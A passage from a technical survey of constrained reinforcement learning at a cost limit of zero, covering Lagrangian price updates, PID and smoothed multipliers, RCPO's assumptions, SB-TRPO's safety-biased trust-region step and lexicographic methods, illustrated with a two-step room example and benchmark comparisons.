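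This is little use to a designer who wants one finished policy. Storing every policy from training and drawing one at random would preserve the average, but it is impractical for large networks. Averaging the network parameters instead can produce a quite different policy. Averaging training curves over several runs can also hide the problem. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker with an upper limit on its height. Its learning looked stable when averaged over several runs, but in a single run the agent swung between walking normally and lying on the ground.

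A two-number game shows where the swings come from. One player chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$, and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both take gradient steps of size $\eta$, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. At $\eta = 0.1$, they are 64% further away after a hundred steps. ReLOAD replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which bends the path inwards. The paper proves that this correction can fail if only one player uses it, so changing the multiplier's update alone may not be enough.

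Ding and colleagues prove that the last policy converges for two methods that update the policy and the multiplier together. The first adds an entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour, and a quadratic term in $\lambda$. It needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ updates, ignoring logarithms, to bring both the loss of reward and the constraint violation within $\varepsilon$, or about a million updates for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The second uses a prediction step similar to ReLOAD's and needs only on the order of $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ updates, although the constant depends on the problem and may be large. Its guarantee also requires that every state be a possible start state and that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often.

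In a small test, the ordinary method's last policy broke the constraint, while both new methods ended within it. Tightening the limit slightly can remove the remaining violation. But both theorems assume Slater's condition. The first method also gives every action at least a small probability, so it can't reach exactly zero cost if an unsafe action is available in any state the agent visits.

Average results are more informative when the cost limit is zero. Under a positive limit, policies far below the limit can offset policies far above it, but this can't happen with a zero limit if all costs are zero or more. For example, if the policies from training have an average cost of 0.001, at most a tenth of them can cost more than 0.01.

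### What changes at a limit of zero

At $d = 0$ the multiplier update adds $\eta J_c(\pi)$, which is never negative, so the price can only rise. Slater's condition also fails. Ding and colleagues use that condition to bound the optimal multiplier:

$$\lambda^* \;\le\; \frac{J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best feasible policy and $\bar\pi$ is any policy whose cost is at least $\xi$ below the limit. In the problem with two actions, choosing the cheap action gives $\xi = 1$ and a bound of $(50 - 0)/1 = 50$, which is exactly the right price. The bound grows without limit as $\xi$ shrinks, and at $d = 0$ it says nothing.

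The required price can still be finite. A CMDP with finitely many states and actions can be written as a linear program, as Moskovitz and colleagues do. Its unknowns are the visit frequencies of state-action pairs, and reward and cost are linear in these frequencies. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. The corners correspond to deterministic policies.

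Let $c_{\min}$ be the least attainable cost and $r_{\mathrm{lex}}$ the highest reward among policies with that cost. Consider the corners that cost more than $c_{\min}$, and let

$$\lambda_0 = \max\left(0,\; \max_{\pi:\, J_c(\pi) > c_{\min}} \frac{J_r(\pi) - r_{\mathrm{lex}}}{J_c(\pi) - c_{\min}}\right).$$

The ratio is the extra reward a corner policy earns per unit of extra cost. At any price above $\lambda_0$, the extra cost outweighs the extra reward at each of these corners. Corners with the least cost but a lower reward also score worse. The maximisers of $J_r - \lambda J_c$ are then exactly the policies with the highest reward among those with the least cost. A fixed price can therefore work at the extreme limit, although it fails at intermediate ones, and every price above $\lambda_0$ gives the same maximisers. The result also holds when no policy has zero cost.

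In the two-step example, $\lambda_0 = 0$, because the unsafe action earns no extra reward. If it earned an extra 0.1, the price would have to exceed 0.1. With the one-in-a-million accidents described earlier, the price would have to exceed a million to keep the agent out. A designer can't calculate $\lambda_0$ without knowing the rewards and costs of all these policies, so it is usually unknown.

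The adaptive rule may also take too long to reach the required price. With $\eta = 0.01$, if an agent always enters and has one accident in a million visits, the price rises by only $10^{-8}$ per update. Reaching a million would take $10^{14}$ updates. In practice, the agent would keep entering despite these rare accidents, and many designers would prefer that anyway.

The argument requires finitely many corners. Suppose an agent chooses a speed $x$ between 0 and 1, receives a reward of $\sqrt{x}$ and incurs a cost of $x$. The best speed at price $\lambda$ is $1/(4\lambda^2)$ for $\lambda \ge 1/2$, which is 0.0025 at $\lambda = 10$. A higher price brings the speed and the cost closer to zero, but no finite price makes them zero. Robots with continuous controls can have this trade-off.

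### The two-step example with a price

For the two-step example at $d = 0$, the Lagrangian is

$$L = p - \lambda pq.$$

At every positive price, the only maximiser is the best zero-cost policy, $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. Whether training reaches it depends on the path of the updates. With very small plain gradient steps, $p$ changes at a rate of $1 - \lambda q$ and $q$ at a rate of $-\lambda p$. While both probabilities stay strictly between 0 and 1, these rates keep the following quantity constant:

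$$p^2 - \left(q - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\right)^2.$$

At $\lambda = 2$, it starts at $0.25 - 0.09 = 0.16$. The probability of entering, $p$, falls to 0.4 while $q$ falls to 0.5, where the expected penalty for entering, $\lambda q$, equals the reward of 1. Then $p$ rises, and training ends at $p = 1$ and $q = 0$.

At $\lambda = 10$, the constant is $0.25 - 0.49 = -0.24$, and $p$ reaches zero while $q$ is still 0.59. The expected charge for entering is then 5.9, far more than the reward. Because the agent no longer enters, the gradient for $q$ is zero, so the charge stays at 5.9 and training ends with a reward of zero.

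The outcome changes where the constant is zero, which happens when $0.8 - 1/\lambda = 0.5$, or $\lambda = 10/3$. From this starting point, every positive price below $10/3$ leads to the best policy, and every price above it leads to $p = 0$. Both outcomes have zero cost, so a price above $10/3$ is no safer here, and it loses all the reward.

The natural gradient avoids this trap. It changes $p$ at a rate of $p(1-p)(1-\lambda q)$ and $q$ at a rate of $-\lambda q(1-q)$. The agent's behaviour inside the room improves at the same speed however rarely it enters. If $t$ is the sum of the step sizes so far, the odds of entering are

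$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.2\,e^{t}}{1-q}.$$

The odds start at 1 and never fall below 0.2, so $p$ never falls below 1/6, the end point of the cost-only natural gradient. The reward term then makes the odds grow exponentially. The next table gives the lowest value of $p$ on the way for three update rules with exact gradients:

| Price $\lambda$ | Plain gradient on the probabilities | Plain gradient on softmax scores | Natural gradient |
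|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0 (stuck) | 0.011 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0 (stuck) | 0.0004 | 0.18 |

Every run ends at the best policy, apart from the two cases that get stuck. Recovery can be slow with softmax scores, because the gradient is tiny when $p$ is near zero. To recover from $p = 0.0004$, the step sizes must add up to at least about 2,500.

These escapes also rely on exact values. At $p = 0.0004$, about 96% of batches of 100 episodes contain no visit to the room, and so no data on how to behave there. With ten hazards in a row, each starting at $q = 0.8$, even the natural gradient at $\lambda = 2$ lowers the probability of entering to about 1.5 in a million before it recovers. At that point, a sampled version would have almost no data to learn from.

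An adaptive multiplier can avoid the trap by rising slowly. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero and the policy takes plain gradient steps. With $\eta = 0.01$, the agent first learns to enter every time. The multiplier then rises to a final value of 0.08, and $q$ falls to zero. With $\eta = 1000$, the multiplier passes $10/3$ almost immediately, and training stops at $p = 0$ with the multiplier at about 17.

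Because the limit is zero, the multiplier can't fall. With a limit of 0.01, it would fall while the agent stayed out, until entering became attractive again. The disadvantage of a slow multiplier is that the agent commits many violations before being deterred, though this is acceptable in a simulator.

A price that rises too far may also explain why PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward when Ganai and colleagues set its cost limit to zero.

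### The assumption behind RCPO

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) proposes RCPO, a widely used version of the adaptive method. RCPO updates its value estimate for the penalised reward fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest. The policy therefore nearly settles for each value of the multiplier before the multiplier changes much.

Their convergence result assumes that every local minimum of the expected cost is feasible. Without this assumption, a gradient method could get stuck at a policy that breaks the limit, because every small change would raise the cost further. Raising the price would not help, since it only gives more weight to the same cost gradient.

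At a limit of zero, the assumption holds in the two-step example because the cost $pq$ has no local minimum except where it is zero. But the point where training got stuck at $\lambda = 10$ also has zero cost, so it satisfies the assumption too. The assumption therefore helps to guarantee safety but not reward.

The assumption fails in the two-door problem from the previous section, where plain descent ends with the agent always using door A. That policy is a local minimum with a cost of 0.5, although a zero-cost policy exists. The robot that can only shift its aim between two gaps in a wall has a similar minimum at the left gap, where it collides 10% of the time. The assumption holds in that problem for a limit of 0.1 but fails for a limit of 0.05. A designer can't easily check the assumption for a large network.

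*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* also warns against fixing a large penalty from the start. In its robot experiments, tasks with higher attainable rewards needed larger penalties to meet the constraint. Early in training, when the agent earns little, a large penalty may outweigh the reward and leave the agent in a poor local optimum. This happens in the two-step example at $\lambda = 10$.

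### Making the multiplier respond faster

The standard update makes the price proportional to the sum of all past violations, apart from its starting value and the floor at zero. Control engineers call this integral control. It responds late, because the sum stays large for some time after the violations have stopped. PID control adds a term for the current violation and one for its latest change. In the notation of Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the price after update $k$ is

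$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\xi_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D\, \partial_k\big),$$

where $\xi_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ is the current violation, $I_k$ is its running sum (never allowed below zero), and $\partial_k$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three gains.

The current-violation term is useful at a limit of zero because it disappears when the violations do. Suppose the price in the two-step example consists only of this term, $K J_c$. If the agent nearly stops entering, the cost and the price both fall almost to zero, and the reward gradient raises $p$ again. With this price, plain gradient steps lead to the best policy for every positive $K$.

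But a price based only on current violations falls to zero when they stop, so it can't fully deter an agent that gains from unsafe behaviour. If the unsafe action earns an extra 0.1, training settles where the price is 0.1. At $K = 10$, this leaves a violation rate of 1%. The running sum removes these remaining violations because it grows as long as any occur, but at $d = 0$ it also never shrinks.

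In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start the target at the policy's initial cost and lower it smoothly to the limit, so that a large violation at the start doesn't cause a sudden jump in price. They also estimate how other influences, such as noise and changes in the policy, are moving the cost, and adjust the price to compensate. PID control is a special case of their rule. They report up to 74% fewer violations and up to 67% lower average costs on standard benchmarks. Lowering the target gradually suits the two-step example, where an early high price does the most damage.

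A single price applies to every state, including those with no hazard nearby. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train a network that gives each state its own price, $\lambda$. They require zero violations from every start state and add a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. The effective price on a violation is then $\lambda + \rho F$, where $F$ is the state's violation measure and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty, so the squared penalty acts like the current-violation term in PID control.

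When $F$ is an expected cost, it is never negative, so each state's multiplier can only rise, as before. The multiplier could fall again if $F$ were a measure that becomes negative at a safe distance from hazards. The paper proves that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions, and it criticizes PID control for lacking such guarantees and for often doing no better than the standard update.

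### Evidence from eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues used eight simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium to test how much the choice of price and update rule matters. In four tasks a robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four it runs under a speed limit. For each task, they trained policies at 25 fixed prices between 0.1 and 10, scaled so that a price of 1 gives the reward and cost gradients equal influence. They then compared the best fixed price for a given limit with the standard update and with PID control. Each setting had ten runs of 35 million steps, for a total of 2,480 runs.

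The best price on cost differed widely between tasks and between cost limits on the same task. This is because the price that leads to a point on the curve of attainable reward against cost equals the slope at that point, wherever the curve is smooth. On one navigation task, the curve was steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, so tight limits needed a much higher price than loose ones.

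No update rule was best throughout. The following count uses the average costs from the last 5% of training:

| Tasks and cost limit | Best fixed price | Standard update | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 10 | 2 of 4 within limit | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Navigation, 25 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Speed, 25 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Speed, 400 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Some average costs were only slightly over the limit, such as 25.35 against a limit of 25, but others were far over. On the Goal task, where a robot has to reach a series of targets, PID control had an average cost of 27.5 under a limit of 10. The standard update kept its average cost to 9.1, but its reward was 6.6, compared with 22.8 when the limit was 25. The fixed price could also fail badly in individual runs. On the four-legged Ant robot with a limit of 25, its reward averaged $-2602$ with a standard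 deviation of 6697, while the standard update averaged 3387 with a standard deviation of 23.

The comparison is not entirely fair to PID control, because it used a single set of gains and switched off the derivative term. It is still good evidence that PID control needs tuning for each task. The study provides less evidence about hard constraints, since its lowest cost limit was 10. Its steep curves suggest that removing the last few units of cost would sacrifice a lot of reward on some tasks.

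### A smoothed multiplier

If the policy is held fixed and its cost $c$ is above the limit, the multiplier's best response is to jump to the highest allowed price. If $c$ is below the limit, the best response is zero. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace this jump with a continuous response. Let $R$ and $C$ be the total reward and cost of an episode. After each batch, their method chooses the price that minimises

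$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{(R-\lambda C)/\tau}\big] + \lambda\,(d - c) + \frac{\lambda^2}{2\beta}.$$

The positive settings $\tau$ and $\beta$ control how strongly the price reacts. Between zero and the highest allowed price, the solution satisfies

$$\lambda = \beta\,\big(c + m(\lambda) - d\big),$$

where $m(\lambda)$ is a second average of the cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high value of $R - \lambda C$. If all episodes cost the same, the price becomes positive once the cost exceeds half the limit. The method therefore starts to charge before the policy breaks the limit.

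On the Ant robot with a limit of 25, the standard multiplier method exceeded the limit after 38.7% of updates, and the smoothed method did so after 6.7%. On a two-legged walker, the rates were 41.7% and 13.0%. Each figure is an average over five runs. Rewards on Ant were nearly equal, at 3206 and 3200.

The improvement seems to come more from penalizing cost earlier. A steadier multiplier doesn't explain it, since the smoothed multiplier moved about ten times as much per update as the standard one. A variant that kept the smoothing but replaced $d - c$ with $d$ exceeded the limit after 52.9% of updates, and one that used $d/2$ did so after 24.8%. Part of the improvement could therefore come from an effectively stricter limit. These rates describe behavior during training. The final average costs on Ant were 22.5 and 19.7, so both methods ended within the limit, but neither was near zero.

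Yu and colleagues also tested their method in 18 settings of HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent sees through a first-person camera. Each setting had a cost limit of 5 or 50. Only their method kept its average cost within the limit in all 18, although the results for the other methods came from archived runs.

The formula behaves differently at a limit of zero. The price is then at most $\beta\,(c + m(0))$, so it returns to zero as the violations disappear, much like a price based only on current violations. Take the version of the two-step example in which the unsafe action earns an extra 0.1. Training settles where the price is 0.1, since the agent then has no reason to prefer either action. At this price, safe and unsafe visits have the same value of $R - \lambda C$, so once the agent always enters, $c$ and $m$ both equal $q$. With the paper's default settings of $\tau = 1$ and $\beta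 = 0.1$, this gives

$$2q = \frac{0.1}{0.1} = 1,$$

and the agent acts unsafely half the time. Raising $\beta$ to 10 would reduce this to 0.5%. The defaults were meant for tasks with much larger costs and limits, so the example shows a need for retuning more than a fault in the method. But no finite $\beta$ brings the violation rate to zero here, and the paper's own theorem on optimal policies assumes a limit above zero.

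## How can an update reach the least cost without giving up reward?

Wagner and colleagues designed Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) for problems where the cost limit is zero. Each update must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, and it uses any remaining freedom to raise reward. The method uses neither a penalty on cost nor a separate recovery phase.

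### A required share of the possible reduction

Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest expected cost of any policy in the trust region around the current policy $\pi_k$. The next policy solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi) \le \delta.$$

The safety bias $\beta$ is a number above 0 and at most 1. In the two-step example with $\delta = 0.01$, the best cost-only update lowers the violation rate from 0.4 to about 0.333. At $\beta = 0.75$, the new policy only has to achieve three quarters of that reduction, which brings the rate to about 0.35, and the update picks the most rewarding policy that meets this requirement. The cost-only update always meets it, so the problem has a solution from any starting policy, feasible or not.

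Setting $\beta = 1$ gives constrained policy optimization (CPO) with a hard constraint. The new policy must then have the lowest cost in the trust region. If that cost is zero, the update maximises reward among the zero-cost policies in the trust region, as CPO does in its feasible phase. If it is positive, the update is CPO's recovery step, except that it picks the policy with the highest reward when several share the lowest cost.

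The safety bias $\beta$ is a share of the largest cost reduction the trust region allows, not of the current cost, so it doesn't depend on the units of reward or cost. If a designer counts each collision as 10 instead of 1, both sides of the cost condition grow tenfold and the update stays the same, whereas a fixed multiplier would need retuning. In the example, the trust region lets the first update remove at most a sixth of the violations, so at $\beta = 0.75$ the update removes about an eighth. Once a zero-cost policy is almost within reach, the condition becomes roughly $J_c(\pi) \le (1-\beta)J_c(\pi_k)$, and each update cuts the cost to a quarter or less.

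SB-TRPO lowers its cost requirement with every update instead of using the bias to set a relaxed cost limit, so it never settles at a tolerated level of cost. Wagner and colleagues note that it therefore doesn't directly support an arbitrary positive limit, such as a battery budget.

### Why the exact update reaches both goals

Let $J_c^*$ be the least attainable cost and $J_r^*$ the highest reward among policies with that cost. The main theorem is that in a finite problem, from any starting policy, the cost $J_c(\pi_k)$ converges to $J_c^*$ for every $\beta \le 1$. When $\beta < 1$, the reward $J_r(\pi_k)$ also converges to $J_r^*$, so the two values together approach the lexicographic optimum.

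The proof relies on mixing policies by their visit frequencies. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time in which policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, and let $d_\pi(s)$ be its total over actions. The mixture that gives a share $\lambda$ to $\pi'$ chooses actions with probability

$$\frac{(1-\lambda)\,d_\pi(s,a) + \lambda\, d_{\pi'}(s,a)}{(1-\lambda)\,d_\pi(s) + \lambda\, d_{\pi'}(s)}.$$

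A mixture's expected reward and cost are the weighted averages of those of its two policies. For example, an equal mixture of the starting policy $(p,q) = (0.5, 0.8)$ and the best policy $(1, 0)$ enters the room 75% of the time and acts unsafely in 20% of episodes, so its $q$ is $0.2/0.75 \approx 0.27$. Averaging the parameters instead would give $(0.75, 0.4)$ and a violation rate of 30%.

The earlier argument for monotone descent applies to the cost. The cost never rises, and it can't settle above $J_c^*$ as long as each update achieves a fixed share of the possible decrease.

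The argument for reward is new here, and it also works by contradiction. The cost converges to $J_c^*$, so every limiting policy has the least cost and the reward can't stay above $J_r^*$. Suppose that along some sequence of updates the reward converges to a value $L$ below $J_r^*$, where $L$ is the lowest such limit. Some of the policies just before those updates converge to a policy $\bar\pi$, which has the least cost and a reward of at least $L$.

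Now mix $\bar\pi$ with a small share of the best least-cost policy. The result, $\pi'$, still has the least cost, lies strictly inside the trust region around $\bar\pi$ and earns more than $L$. Then mix the current policy $\pi_k$ with a share $\beta$ of $\pi'$. The cost of this candidate is

$$(1-\beta)\,J_c(\pi_k) + \beta\, J_c^* \;\le\; (1-\beta)\,J_c(\pi_k) + \beta\, c_k^*,$$

and the right-hand side is exactly what the update allows. Late in training the candidate also lies inside the trust region. The update maximises reward, so the next policy earns at least $(1-\beta)J_r(\pi_k) + \beta J_r(\pi')$. In the limit this is more than $L$, which is a contradiction.

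The condition $\beta < 1$ keeps the divergence in the trust region finite. At $\beta = 1$, the candidate would be $\pi'$ itself, which may assign zero probability to an action that $\pi_k$ still takes occasionally, and the divergence would then be infinite. With $\beta < 1$, the candidate includes a share $1-\beta$ of the current policy, so it can still take every such action.

Suppose cost-only training in the two-step example has brought the policy close to $p = 1/6$ and $q = 0$, with a tiny violation rate left. Mixing in 6% of the best policy gives a zero-cost policy that enters with probability 0.217. The candidate at $\beta = 0.75$ enters with probability 0.204 and has a quarter of the current violations. It satisfies the cost condition and earns more reward than the current policy, so SB-TRPO moves past this point. A cost-only update would use the entire trust region to remove the last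 violations, and would slightly lower $p$.

### What the theorem assumes

Like the earlier argument about cost alone, the theorem requires the true values of all policies in the trust region. It also assumes that each update finds the global maximum. Neither assumption holds when a neural network is trained from sampled episodes. Wagner and colleagues list the restriction to finite problems as a limitation.

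The theorem also gives no rate. The share of the best policy that fits inside the trust region depends on the unknown limit $\bar\pi$, and the proof doesn't establish when the iterates come close enough to it. The reward may fall for many updates before it rises. The policies themselves need not converge, since several may tie for the highest reward.

A $\beta$ just below 1 has the same guarantee as a $\beta$ of 0.5, and the guarantee changes abruptly at 1. The early updates change gradually with $\beta$, however, so a value just below 1 may behave almost the same as CPO over a realistic training run.

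Reaching the lexicographic target can also be a drawback. In the version of the room where even the safe action causes an accident once in a million times, the least-cost policy never enters. Suppose an exact version of SB-TRPO has reached $p \approx 1$ and $q \approx 0$. At $\delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.75$, the next update must still achieve three quarters of the available cost reduction, however small that reduction is, so it lowers $p$ by about 0.75%. Later updates continue until the agent stays out and earns nothing. In practice, sampling noise would hide accidents this rare.

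### The step with gradients

To make the update computable, Wagner and colleagues use the linear and quadratic approximations described earlier for trust regions. Let $\Delta_c$ be the cost step, which reduces the predicted cost as much as the trust region allows. The problem becomes

$$\max_\Delta\; \langle g_r, \Delta\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle g_c, \Delta\rangle \le \beta\,\langle g_c, \Delta_c\rangle, \qquad \tfrac12 \Delta^\top F \Delta \le \delta.$$

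If the ordinary reward step already lowers cost enough, it is the solution. Otherwise, for $\beta < 1$ and gradients that are not parallel, the solution points along $F^{-1}(g_r - \lambda g_c)$, as if cost had a price $\lambda$. With $a = g_r^\top F^{-1} g_r$, $b = g_r^\top F^{-1} g_c$ and $h = g_c^\top F^{-1} g_c$, that price is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{h}\left(b + \beta\sqrt{\frac{ah - b^2}{1-\beta^2}}\right).$$

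Wagner and colleagues give $\lambda$ as the unique positive root of a quadratic equation, but the equation can have two positive roots. In the two-step example at $\beta = 0.75$, the roots are 0.17 and 1.50, and only the larger one lowers cost. The smaller one appears only because the derivation squares both sides, and a program that used it would raise cost.

Unlike a learned multiplier, the penalty weight $\lambda$ is computed afresh from the current gradients at each update. As $q$ goes to zero in the example, $\lambda$ grows without limit, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{q}$, and the penalty for the unsafe action grows with it. But the penalty for entering the room is $\lambda q$, which shrinks towards zero.

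### The practical rule

Solving for the exact step requires accurate natural gradients and their inner products. Wagner and colleagues consider this fragile for large or badly conditioned Fisher matrices. They compute two separate steps with the conjugate gradient method instead. The reward step $\Delta_r$ raises the predicted reward as much as the trust region allows, and $\Delta_c$ is the cost step. The update is a weighted average,

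$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_r + \mu\,\Delta_c.$$

The quadratic trust region is a convex set, so every such average of two steps inside it is inside too. Moving weight from the cost step to the reward step never lowers the predicted reward, so the rule chooses the smallest $\mu$ that delivers the required cost reduction. Let $e_r$ be the predicted cost change of the reward step and $e_c$ that of the cost step. The weighted average changes the predicted cost by $(1-\mu)\,e_r + \mu\, e_c$, and setting this equal to $\beta e_c$ gives

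$$\mu = \frac{e_r - \beta e_c}{e_r - e_c}.$$

If this is negative, the reward step alone reduces cost by more than required, and $\mu$ is 0. $\mu$ is also 0 when the cost gradient is zero.

The formula is easier to interpret with the angle $\varphi$ between the reward and cost gradients, measured in the Fisher metric, so that $\cos\varphi = b/\sqrt{ah}$. A small angle means that the changes which raise reward also raise cost. Whenever $\cos\varphi \ge -\beta$, the weight is

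$$\mu = \frac{\beta + \cos\varphi}{1 + \cos\varphi}.$$

If the gradients are perpendicular, $\mu = \beta$. As a fraction of what a pure reward step would gain, the predicted change in reward is

$$1 - \beta - \cos\varphi \quad\text{(weighted average)}, \qquad \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,\sin\varphi - \beta\cos\varphi \quad\text{(exact step)}.$$

At $\beta = 0.75$, the weighted average raises reward only if $\varphi$ is more than about 76 degrees, while the exact step raises it above about 49 degrees. When the two steps conflict, averaging them cancels part of each and leaves some of the trust region unused. The exact step uses the rest of the region for changes that raise reward without affecting the predicted cost.

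The second theorem by Wagner and colleagues concerns the weighted average with exact gradients. If the cost gradient is not zero, a sufficiently short step along $\Delta$ lowers the true cost. If also $\beta < 1$, the reward gradient is not zero and

$$\langle g_r, \Delta_c\rangle \ge 0,$$

then a sufficiently short step does not lower the true reward. This alignment condition requires that the cost step by itself doesn't reduce the predicted reward, which means that $\varphi$ is at least 90 degrees. It rules out conflict between the gradients and is stricter than necessary, since the formula above predicts a rise in reward from about 76 degrees at $\beta = 0.75$. The theorem also promises only local improvement. Unlike the first theorem, it doesn't say where repeated updates lead.

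In the full algorithm, a line search shortens the step until the measured divergence is within $\delta$ and the estimated cost has not risen. It doesn't check that the shortened step still achieves the share $\beta$. The version in the main experiments estimates advantages from the total rewards and costs of recorded episodes instead of training a second network to predict them.

If a batch contains no violations, the estimated cost gradient is zero, so the rule takes a full reward step. This helps the agent leave an overcautious policy, but the step doesn't depend on how close the agent is to unsafe behaviour. Wagner and colleagues say this is why policies with almost no cost sometimes became unsafe again for a while on a task where a robot circles inside a boundary.

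### One step in the two-step example

At $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, the natural reward gradient is $(0.25, 0)$ and the natural cost gradient is $(0.2, 0.16)$. The angle between them is about 35 degrees, so they conflict strongly. The table gives the predicted changes divided by the radius of the trust region, $\sqrt{2\delta}$. For $\delta = 0.01$, the predicted changes are the table entries multiplied by 0.141.

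| Update | Change in $p$ | Change in $q$ | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost step ($\beta = 1$) | −0.41 | −0.33 | −0.49 |
| Exact step, $\beta = 0.75$ | −0.12 | −0.55 | −0.37 |
| Exact step, $\beta = 0.5$ | +0.05 | −0.56 | −0.24 |
| Weighted average, $\beta = 0.75$ | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.37 |
| Weighted average, $\beta = 0.5$ | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.24 |

The exact step changes a great deal when it has to achieve only three quarters of the possible cost reduction ($\beta = 0.75$). It then lowers $q$ far more than the cost step does and barely changes $p$. At $\beta = 0.5$ it even makes entering more likely. The weighted average at $\beta = 0.75$ reduces cost as much as the exact step does, but the reward falls by more than twice as much. It puts a weight of $\mu = 0.86$ on the cost step and uses only 57% of the permitted divergence.

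For this problem the angle satisfies

$$\cos^2\varphi = \frac{(1-p)\,q}{1-pq},$$

which is $2/3$ at the start. The weighted average raises $p$ only once this ratio falls below $(1-\beta)^2$, or 0.0625 at $\beta = 0.75$. For the exact step, the threshold is $1-\beta^2$, or about 0.44. The ratio is positive whenever both $p$ and $q$ lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the alignment condition in the second theorem fails at every such point. In this example, the theorem guarantees lower cost at each step but never guarantees that the reward will hold up.

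### From the first step to the last

Measuring how much reward the agent loses before it recovers requires following the whole path of updates. In each episode, the agent stays out, visits safely or commits a violation. The square roots of the probabilities of these three outcomes are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, and Fisher distance is proportional to distance along its surface. With exact gradients and very small steps, a cost-only update moves straight away from the pole that represents certain violation, while the exact rule keeps a constant angle to that direction, like a ship on a constant compass course.

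A calculation along these paths gives the following values of $p$:

| Rule | Lowest $p$ on the way | $p$ when the cost reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Cost only ($\beta = 1$) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Weighted average, $\beta = 0.75$ | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Weighted average, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Exact step, $\beta = 0.75$ | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Exact step, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 1 |

With a finite trust region, the policy gets very close to zero cost at these points but still has a tiny violation rate. The cost-only rule stays there, but for $\beta < 1$ the angle between the gradients approaches 90 degrees and $p$ keeps rising to 1. So even the weighted average reaches the best zero-cost policy in this example, although the second theorem doesn't guarantee it.

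The delay is moderate. At $\delta = 0.01$, the cost gets close to zero after about 10 updates for $\beta = 1$, 13 for $\beta = 0.75$ and 19 for $\beta = 0.5$. The weighted average at $\beta = 0.75$ then needs at least 14 more updates to bring $p$ near 1, or about 57 if the reward step keeps its weight of only a quarter in every update.

Suppose the agent has to pass ten hazards after entering, at first acts unsafely at each with probability 0.8, and the episode ends at the first violation. The gap between the two rules is then much wider. Cost-only training reduced the probability of entering from one half to about one in ten million. At $\beta = 0.75$, the agent still enters 49% of the time under the exact rule when the cost reaches zero, but only about 1.5 times in a million under the weighted average. However, the exact rule works by improving behaviour at hazards that the agent hardly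 ever reaches. At the start, the agent gets to the tenth hazard in about one episode in four million, so no realistic batch would contain the data for that step, and keeping reward in the update doesn't remove the need for data that covers these hazards.

### The same idea in general optimisation

A similar rule exists for bilevel optimisation, where the task is to minimise one function among the minimisers of another. *Stochastic Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes dynamic barrier gradient descent, which changes the preferred direction as little as possible while requiring a set amount of descent in the function with priority. In terms of reward and cost, its step follows $g_r - \lambda g_c$ with

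$$\lambda = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \beta\,\|g_c\|^2 + \langle g_r, g_c\rangle\big)}{\|g_c\|^2}.$$

The first term in the numerator adds the required decrease in cost, and the second cancels the part of the reward gradient that would raise cost. At the start of the two-step example, $\beta = 0.75$ gives a multiplier of 1.65. The balance between reward and cost depends on the units here, because $\beta$ is not a share of the largest cost reduction in a trust region, as it is in SB-TRPO. Counting each violation as 10 makes the cost part of the step about five times as long, while SB-TRPO's step wouldn't change.

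Some convergence guarantees don't cover the lower-ranked objective. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) combines ranked objectives into a single function, with a parameter that gradually makes their ranking stricter. It guarantees convergence only for the highest-ranked objective, and only to a stationary point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement. If safety ranks highest, such a guarantee doesn't distinguish an agent that never enters the room from one that always enters and acts safely.

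### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) pursue the same target in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, without requiring each update to reduce the cost. Their methods take any number of reward functions, ranked by priority. For safety, the first is minus the cost and the second is the task reward. They point out that this suits a designer who wants the safest possible policy but doesn't know how safe a policy the environment allows.

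One family of their algorithms learns a value $Q_i(s,a)$ for each objective $i$. To choose an action, the agent keeps those whose value for the highest-ranked objective is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best. From these it keeps the ones that are nearly best for the next objective, and so on. It also takes random actions with a probability that shrinks over time. In the version based on Q-learning, each observed transition from $s$ to $s'$ changes the value estimates by

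$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')\Big),$$

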